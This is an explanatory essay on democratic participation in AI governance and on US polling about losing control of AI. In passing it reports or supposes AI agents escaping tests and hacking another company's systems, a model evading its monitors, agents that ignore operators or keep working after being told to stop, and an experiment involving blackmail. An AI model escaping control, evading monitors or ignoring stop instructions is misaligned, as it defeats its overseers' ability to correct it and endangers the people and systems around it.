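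The danger is greater when a majority believes that it is enforcing the truth. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a "homogenizing" kind of democracy, which assumes that most people share the correct values and pushes ideological minorities to go along. Masley contrasts this with a society whose rules stop Christians from forcing others to attend church. Most democracies limit majorities with constitutional rights and independent courts, which could bind a public vote on AI as they bind a legislature. Leaving the decision to companies would not protect minorities better, since a few executives could impose the same losses without winning a vote.

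Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that public participation is much more demanding for a system with worldwide reach, such as ChatGPT, than for a medical tool, because many more people have a stake in it. Neither a national public nor its parliament can speak for people in other countries, but elected governments, unlike citizens' assemblies, can sign treaties. Countries without an AI industry might still have little bargaining power in the negotiations.

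### Speed and rivalry

Public deliberation takes months. DemocracyNext notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but it concludes that the public should be involved earlier. People who worry about international competition think the delay is dangerous. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the director of the campaign group Build American AI told the New York Post that the main result of "AI doomerism" would be that America "will fall behind". The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan newsletter article, called plans to slow AI development "unilateral disarmament". On this view, a country that waits for its citizens to deliberate will lose its lead to a less cautious rival, which will build the most capable systems under its own rules, so the delay will not have protected anyone.

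A six-month consultation need not delay companies at all if they can keep working while it takes place. If they have to stop, a country with a nine-month lead would still be three months ahead at the end, but one with a three-month lead would be three months behind. Delay is therefore a much stronger objection to the "democratic greenlight" that Lazar and Pascal want than to an assembly that meets while development continues. The objection also applies to legislatures, which can take years to pass a law, so it supports leaving decisions to company experts or a regulator that already has emergency powers.

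The argument from rivalry also assumes that the winner of the race can control what it builds. If nobody could control the system, finishing first would bring no advantage. A slowdown also does not have to be unilateral. The plan that The Dossier attacked, for example, included negotiations with China. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that democratic processes could help ease races between developers, and that they would cost a company much less than late compliance with regulation or a loss of public trust. These are predictions, and a government that believes its rival is about to overtake it may not want to test them.

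### Findings that are dangerous to publish

A full account of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone build another system that does the same. Seger and colleagues describe a comparable danger in AI that people could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons. Proponents of this view argue that people with security clearance should decide, because citizens cannot properly weigh evidence that is withheld from them.

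But citizens may not need the dangerous details to decide whether to allow a system. They need to know how often the model evaded its monitors, under what conditions, and how confident the evaluators are, but not the code. If they need more, they could hear it in a closed session, as parliamentary committees on intelligence already do. They would still have to trust whoever chose what to withhold, and a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. An independent regulator with full access could check whether the withheld results were hazardous, so the need for secrecy is a better argument for trusting regulators than for trusting companies.

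### Who shapes public fear

Some critics attribute the public's fear of AI to well-funded advocacy. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces warnings of extinction to the rationality movement, which grew out of online forums about better reasoning, and the overlapping effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. She says that three wealthy donors enabled hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to spread, and that journalists quote these organisations' warnings without mentioning their funders. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, went further and blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money". Sacks cited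 a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

If campaigners had manufactured public opinion, consulting the public would mostly mean hearing the campaigners' views. Campaigners do spend money on persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) found that safety groups were paying popular video makers. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views for ControlAI, a British campaign group. Another video maker reached 10 million views with a video about an Anthropic experiment after changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder".

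However, views do not show that anyone changed their mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work for the foundation, concludes that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection with their own lives. The foundation has a stake in this conclusion because it wants to find messages that work better, but Weiss-Blatt agrees with it. An issue of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, which appears in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, says that extinction narratives "failed to resonate with the public". If so, those narratives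 can't explain much of the public's distrust.

Sacks's comparison between China and the United States is weak evidence too, because the countries differ in media, politics and recent economic growth as well as in how much safety campaigners spend. Public distrust also has more ordinary causes. Fortune (2026) reports that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, months before a former Anthropic researcher's warning about AI went viral in September. Readers also create some of the demand for frightening stories. Weiss-Blatt's own article mentions that a Guardian piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases.

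Industry money shapes opinion as well. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light regulation and is backed by Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 US midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, some of it from Anthropic, so industry money went to both sides. Sacks also backs a group that planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The money's influence has limits, however, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI political groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

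AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reverses Weiss-Blatt's accusation, arguing that the large AI companies gained from talk of extinction because politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias in existing systems. Neither account shows whether the fear is justified, since a paid message can be true. Lobbying is also a poor reason to prefer legislators to citizens, because lobbyists already target legislators and would have less time to reach citizens chosen by lottery to serve for a few weekends.

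### Dividing values from means

One compromise would let citizens settle the values and leave the means to experts, as in Dewey's example of the wearer who reports that a shoe pinches and the shoemaker who mends it. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a version for AI. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk society should accept and for what purposes. Technical specialists would diagnose incidents, which requires speed and sometimes secrecy. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand, and citizens would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. This addresses much of the concern about competence and speed while leaving the public a real role.

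The division fails when experts have to turn a value into a decision. Suppose citizens agree to accept at most a 3% chance of catastrophe from a company's new system, and three equally qualified teams estimate the chance at 0.2%, 2% and 15%. The company may proceed if the median estimate of 2% is used, but not if the mean of about 5.7% is used. The citizens didn't specify which figure to use, so whoever picks one is also deciding how cautious to be. Citizens could settle this in advance by requiring every credible estimate to fall below 3%, but somebody would then have to decide which estimates are credible.

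The choice of means also involves values. A government might reduce a risk equally by delaying a system for a year or by monitoring everyone who uses it, but people who care about privacy would not regard the two as equivalent. Xiyue's main example, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, did not separate values from means either. Its members started from an emissions target and worked out policies to meet it, so they were choosing means as well as weighing values. Steingrüber and Baum describe a different mixture, in which the public says which considerations matter and experts add any that are missing or veto some of them. That veto gives experts back part of the decision about values.

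Reviewing decisions afterwards works only if people can still correct the mistake. If an AI agent escaped from one company's servers and engineers later shut it down, people could examine how the regulator handled it. After an irreversible loss of control, a review would come too late, so the public could have an effective say only beforehand, when the experts' estimates were least certain.

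## The case that consultation without power is not democratic

Other critics want the public to have a say over AI development but think that surveys, forums and advisory panels rarely provide one. In their view, asking people for their opinion is democratic only if the answer can bind whoever asked. *Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) reviewed recent research on participatory AI and found that most of it informed or consulted people without sharing control with them.

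### Arnstein's ladder of participation

The criticism comes from American city politics. In the 1960s, federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes told cities to involve poor residents, and many cities did so without giving up any power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked forms of participation on eight rungs by how far citizens could determine the outcome. The AI examples in this table are illustrations, not Arnstein's own.

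| Rung | What citizens get | A possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | A public body that runs its own AI laboratory |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of seats, or a veto | A binding public vote on releasing a model |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | A joint board of citizens and executives |
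| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while others decide | An advisory citizens' assembly |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | A company survey |
| 3. Informing | One-way information | A published system card |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to correct their attitudes | A course to cure people of fearing AI |
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | A panel that endorses a finished plan |

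Arnstein called manipulation and therapy "nonparticipation". She classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism, because people could speak but could not make anyone act. In her view, citizen power began with partnership.

A company survey belongs on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, where she put attitude surveys. The results of such surveys are not binding, and they can also mislead. In Arnstein's example, poor mothers repeatedly asked for small playgrounds, but most answered without knowing their options. They might have chosen differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

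An advisory assembly is one rung higher, at placation. Its members hear evidence and can propose a detailed plan, but the company can still reject it. If the company has already decided and only wants the members' endorsement, the assembly drops to manipulation. A binding vote counts as delegated power, and so would the public veto in the *Statement on Superintelligence* if a law enforced it. Neither is citizen control, because the company would still run the system and might have written the question.

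A method's name is therefore a poor guide to its rung on Arnstein's ladder. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) classed citizens' juries as a form of citizen power, but a jury that can only advise would be placation by Arnstein's definition.

The ladder also measures only power. A binding vote among a company's keenest customers would rank above a carefully chosen assembly that could only advise, even though the assembly would represent the public better. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can overrule the company on individual posts, but Ovadya and colleagues point out that Meta did not design it to be representative. They grade the quality of a process separately from its power, and they warn that binding a company to the result of a poor process can be risky. Their scale for power runs from level 0, where the company decides alone, to level 5, where the public also decides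 when and how public decisions take place. Surveys and advisory assemblies are at level 1, because they only inform the company.

### Who sets the terms

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which involving a community lends legitimacy to a project without giving that community much influence. They pointed out that much participation in AI is work. People who solve picture puzzles to prove that they are human, for instance, are labelling data for machine learning, usually unpaid. Other participation is short-term consultation. When cities require a workshop before granting a building permit, the workshop can become a performance, because the experts don't have to act on what they hear. Sloane and colleagues preferred long-term partnerships, but doubted that companies could sustain them while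 trying to sell one product everywhere at little extra cost.

In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) found a precedent for consultation without power in British colonial rule in Africa, which worked through local chiefs and so could claim local consent. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and they support participation in general, but they insist that exercises convened by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". People at a company workshop do not have a democratic citizen's right to hold decision-makers to account.

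According to this argument, whoever chooses the question, the participants and how the answer is used keeps the power. For example, a company that plans to sell an AI agent with access to customers' email might invite 100 of those customers to discuss it. The company asks when the agent should check with its user before sending a message, so nobody discusses whether it should have access to email at all. Office workers whose jobs the agent might replace are not invited. Afterwards the company adopts the suggestions that are cheap to implement and drops the rest, so it has given up none of its power over the decision, even if everyone spoke freely.

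An employee of a large technology company told Groves and colleagues about more open interference, an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is one anecdote from 12 interviews, which took place before the best-known company experiments of 2023. The interviews as a whole suggested that participation in commercial laboratories gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

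Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that better behaviour by companies would not solve the problem. A benevolent dictator's subjects live well only as long as the dictator wishes, and the people a company consults are in a similar but much milder position. Someone has to frame the question in any vote, even a referendum, so the objection is only to one interested party making all three choices.

### How a model behaves and whether to build it

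Arnstein described officials who asked residents to sign a proposal for a neighbourhood services centre costing $2 million a year. Nobody asked whether the neighbourhood needed one, and the centre only referred people to the same waiting lines at the same agencies across town. Consultations on AI often leave out the same question. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that people who take part in designing a system often cannot refuse it.

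In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public views on how models should behave. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects in an essay that the programme was purely advisory and had no connection with OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. It makes a similar complaint about the principles that members of the American public wrote for Anthropic's chatbot, which affected only part of the model's training. It also calls some of the principles uninformed, including "AI should be controlled and have limits". That principle is a poor instruction for a chatbot, but it makes sense as an opinion about development priorities, which the exercise did not cover.

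In an example from Ovadya and colleagues, a company lets a binding public process set the rules for a model's behaviour but keeps a veto over the public's decision on releasing it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) calls for public input into the tests that determine whether a company releases a model. Even that input could come too late to prevent loss of control, because companies run powerful models on their own servers before release, and a model could escape their control there. The public would need a say before training, or at least before the company started using the model internally.

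Such questions are hard to word well. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to consult the public about general-purpose systems because the systems have so many uses. One recalled an unfocused discussion of AI's benefits and harms that the company did not find useful. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that participation needs a clear target, such as a particular model, standard or deployment that public input could change. On a ballot, "Should AI be safe?" would be useless, but voters' answer to "May a company train an agent to copy itself to other machines?" would at least be something a regulator could enforce.

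### Proposed remedies

One remedy is for companies to make binding commitments before they consult anyone. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic's exercise would have reached level 2 if the company had fixed in advance its criteria for editing or rejecting the public's principles, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met, so the company can't avoid a vote by not calling one. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also recommends audit rights and "pause triggers", which would be useful if an agent began to ignore its operators.

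A company may break a voluntary promise, so Maas and Moreno Inglés want some of these duties in law. An independent person or body would join the design process and advise on whom to include. Developers would disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The European Union's AI Act is much weaker because it only suggests that developers involve outsiders "when relevant". Courts or regulators would have to enforce any stricter duty, so this remedy needs elected governments as well as direct participation.

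Legal rights are worth less to people who cannot afford advice, which is one reason for public funding. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents could pay their leaders and hire and fire their own technical staff. In Philadelphia, the residents' council held five of the 11 seats on a policy committee and had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for organisers and planners. An assembly on AI could use public money to hire evaluators independent of the company. The Collective Intelligence Project also wants governments to invest in publicly governed data, computing power and expertise. That investment might produce systems that people want, but it would not stop a private company from building one despite public fears.

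Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue for a right to object to an AI system after its release, on the grounds that consent to being governed is continuous and people must be able to withdraw it. Under their proposal, people would report problems with the system, an organisation would combine the reports, and certain patterns would lead to action, such as a return to an earlier version. The proposal is modelled on the US vaccine monitoring system, in which a single report proves little but an unusually high rate of one side effect prompts an investigation. Such reporting would suit common, reversible harms and could also catch early signs of a control problem, such as agents that keep working after users tell them to stop.

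Other proposals would give the public control over what companies need to build AI. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, and kept the recordings from companies so that they could decide what anyone built with them. A data trust usually gives authority over data to trustees, while a data commons leaves decisions with the community, according to an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Withholding data works when it is scarce, but a company training a model on English text can manage without any one community's contribution.

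Control over computing power offers more influence, because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips and a few companies own most of them. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest exploring cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership, though they admit that nobody has a clear plan for creating them. Whoever controlled the chips could refuse to supply a dangerous training run, but a government racing a rival might have its own reasons to go ahead.

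### Whether advice without power can work

Defenders of consultation reply that advice can improve a decision without binding anyone, and Arnstein's own article contains an example. Local shops in Denver overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. But the planners were missing a fact they had little reason to resist, while a company that stands to earn billions from a release has a strong reason to resist advice to cancel it.

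Advice and complaints can also create pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model about a week after users began to complain that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. Dai and colleagues suspect the complaints worked partly because the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread online, which many serious faults are not.

Even sham participation can have this effect. In the federal Model Cities programme, about 15 of the first 75 cities came to share significant power with residents, in all but one case because angry residents demanded it. This supports the defenders, since earlier consultations had given residents something to organise against, but it also supports Arnstein, since residents gained power by refusing to settle for more consultation. A neighbourhood can organise more easily than millions of scattered AI users can. *Contesting the public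 interest in AI governance* lists the ability to organise as one of three conditions for effective public opposition, along with separation of powers and independent information.

Who receives the advice also matters, because a parliament that rejects an assembly's proposal has to face voters and a company does not. The politician Daniel Patrick Moynihan similarly defended city councils as representatives of the community. Arnstein cited Adam Walinsky's reply about Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 people. The district had received no urban renewal money in 15 years, and it got its first member of Congress in 1968 only after a lawsuit. Advice may be enough where elected bodies respond to the people giving it, but not everyone can count on their elected bodies to respond.

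Settling the dispute would require knowing how often advice changes an organiser's plans. The share of recommendations that a company adopts does not show this. A company that adopts 30 out of 40 recommendations can advertise a rate of 75%. But if it had already planned to do 28 of those 30, the public changed its plans on only two of the 12 recommendations it had not already planned to carry out, or about 17%.

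A useful record would therefore start before the consultation. It would set out the company's existing plan, who wrote the question and chose the participants, whether the participants could reject the project, and what the company had promised to do with their answer. Afterwards, it would list each recommendation, the company's decision and reasons, and what the company gave up by complying. Someone would have to keep updating it for years, because pressure can take that long to have an effect.

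Existing records fall well short of this. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI policy in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and found that neither the US nor Colombia had documented how officials responded to public feedback. Even the influence of Anthropic's exercise is unclear. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run it, wrote in 2024 that the newest Claude model "was based on the constitution we created", but Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause to train a deployed model. Groves and colleagues found that companies have little incentive to publish such details.

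*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would track public contributions and their influence over time, and Sloane and colleagues suggested a searchable database of failures. Such records would not by themselves give the public any power. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participatory AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it constrain institutions. The most informative records would cover cases where the public asked a company to give up something valuable. If companies often delayed or cancelled systems after non-binding advice, the case for insisting on formal power would be much weaker, but if they followed the advice only when they had little to lose, the critics of consultation without power would be right.

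## What people believe about losing control of AI

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could escape human control or threaten humanity, and majorities have agreed with similar statements since 2023. Most also want AI companies to slow down and to meet safety standards that the companies don't set themselves. Americans agree much less about how likely a catastrophe is, how much the issue matters compared with other problems, and who should be in charge.

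### How many people are concerned

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. AI safety was in the news at the time. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company's systems, and earlier in September an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger to humanity.

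Some of this concern may be about misuse, not loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People who chose misuse may also worry about autonomous AI. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more of them worried about what people would do with the models.

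The same polls found wide support for caution. In the CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

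### Whether concern has grown

The Pew Research Center has the longest regular series. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The figures for age groups come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the rest come from Pew's *Wave 195* (2026).

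| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. The 2021 question had slightly different wording, so the first comparison is less exact. Overall concern has hardly changed since, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The most recent survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample. Margins for single age groups are larger, but the fall among people aged 50 to 64 continued through three surveys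 in a row.

Pew's question measures general concern, which could be about jobs, children or privacy. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked more directly about danger to humanity. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults agreed that AI could threaten civilisation (Papadopoulos, 2023, *61% of Americans believe AI threatens civilization, reveals new poll*). In August 2025, 58% of adults feared that AI could risk the future of humankind (Government Technology, *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*). In October 2026, 62% of 3,526 registered voters thought that AI might escape control and endanger humanity's future, which was little different from the result among voters in August 2025 (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). The wording and the population changed between polls, so differences of a few points mean little, but there is no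 sign of a large increase. However, a question about what *could* happen may not detect whether people have gone from slightly worried to very worried.

Quinnipiac's polls allow a comparison within 2026. In March and again in September, it asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. The March release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the share expecting more harm at 55%, from 1,397 adults with a margin of 3.3 points. In September, after the summer's incident, it was 53%. Either figure could be too high or too low, so the margin for the difference between them is larger than the margin for each. For two independent samples, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

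√(3.3² + 3.5²) = √(10.89 + 12.25) ≈ 4.8

The measured change was therefore a fall of 2 points, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A large rise in pessimism after the incident is unlikely, but polls of this size could easily miss a small one. The question is also a poor test of the incident's effect, because someone could become much more afraid of runaway agents and still find AI useful every day.

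A clearer change came earlier, when the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. Many of the new pessimists had probably been undecided before.

Opinion on the speed of AI development was also much the same before and after the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. The February survey, Pew Research Center's *Wave 187* (2026), had 5,119 respondents. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the higher figure in May may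 reflect a different question more than a temporary change of mind.

### Control compared with jobs and other worries

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with their other concerns. Many people rate loss of control as important when they can rate every issue that way, since they don't have to choose between issues. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could get out of control and put humankind at risk.

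Other polls find that worry about jobs is widespread and rising. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found 79% expecting fewer jobs within ten years. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

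Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rank it among their top political issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), an article in the American magazine *The Argument*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

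It seems odd to think extinction is likely and still rank it below concerns such as the price of groceries. Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without thinking hard about it. Others may believe it but see nothing that they or their representatives could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The 6% may also be out of date, because the poll was taken before the news of the summer and autumn, and by October AI had become a significant issue in the midterm campaign.

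### How the question changes the answer

Between 17% and 73% of Americans appear to believe that AI endangers humanity, depending on the question. The table adds three polls to those above. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) asked how concerned people were about "AI dominating humans". The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported an early Quinnipiac poll that made people choose between two predictions. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll that asked people to grade the risk.

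| What people said | When and whom | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026, 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% |
| They are concerned about "AI dominating humans" | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Verasight | 69% |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | October 2026, 3,526 voters | CNA | 62% |
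| AI will threaten humanity (the alternative was "help") | May 2023, 1,819 adults | The Hill | 54% |
| AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity, or almost certainly will | September 2026, 2,064 adults | Blaze Media | 37% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026, 3,008 voters | Jain | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | September 2026, 2,064 adults | Blaze Media | 17% |

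Much of the spread in poll results comes from the difference between "could" and "will". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can honestly say that it could happen, that it worries them, and that it is unlikely. Quinnipiac's figures of 54% in 2023 and 73% in 2026 don't show a 19-point rise in fear, because Quinnipiac asked for a prediction in 2023 and about concern in 2026.

The answer scale also affects the total. Verasight offered nothing between "not at all concerned" and "somewhat concerned", so anyone with a slight worry had to choose the second. About 28% did, and only 41% were very or extremely concerned. The share of people who say they are "concerned" depends even more on the question format. In March 2026, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to tick all the feelings they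 had about advances in AI from a list. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". Evidently, some people who tell an interviewer they are somewhat concerned prefer a milder word when it is offered.

Offering a middle option also lowers the share of people who say AI does more harm than good. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac offered no such option, and 55% said more harm in March. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. Gallup's figure also fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before returning to 39%, a dip that does not appear in Pew's series.

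Some poll respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. They were not necessarily confused, since the two statements are compatible, but a campaigner or a company could give a misleading impression by quoting only one of the figures. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 67% of respondents to the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI would have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control". This wording is ambiguous because it could describe either a runaway system or something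 like the effect of social media on teenagers.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which drew on responses from more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. They explained why in response to an open question, which avoids suggesting answers. The main reasons were that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not subject to enough control and regulation. "Control" here seems to mean supervision of the technology and its makers. The possibility that a system could defeat attempts to shut it down was not among the main reasons, at least before the events of 2026.

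Support for halting development varies as much as fear does. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. When Politico asked whether to pause or continue, 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. People who would prefer to slow down often choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue.

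Choices between abstract goals can also exaggerate agreement. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 73% said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. But only 55% said slowing development would be a good thing, while 13% called it a bad thing and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. At least 18% of respondents therefore put safety first without endorsing a slowdown.

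### The public compared with AI company staff and experts

The widest measured gap between the public and AI company staff is over what AI will soon be able to do. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports August surveys in which 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Staff at a company that sells AI have reasons to be optimistic about it, but they also see new models before anyone else.

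Outside experts also disagree with one another. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) said 2047. That milestone is much harder than a single great discovery, so the dates do not contradict Anthropic's staff, but they do show that many specialists expect AI to take decades to fully replace professionals.

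Neither survey included a question about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and people who expect rapid progress don't necessarily expect disaster. Fear of AI also does not seem to depend on expecting rapid progress. If 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and only 39% expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, then at least a third of adults are concerned without expecting such a discovery.

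The best-known survey of specialists about this danger is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% in another group, whose question named human inability to control AI as the cause. A specific cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so wording evidently affects experts' answers too. Their numbers are also hard to compare with public polls, because a researcher who answers "5%" might call the risk moderate, significant or unlikely.

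People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI are a poor measure of what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. In it, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but the average respondent judged only 48% of 12 statements about it correctly. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Because these groups are based on self-ratings, the difference may not mean that informed people worry more.

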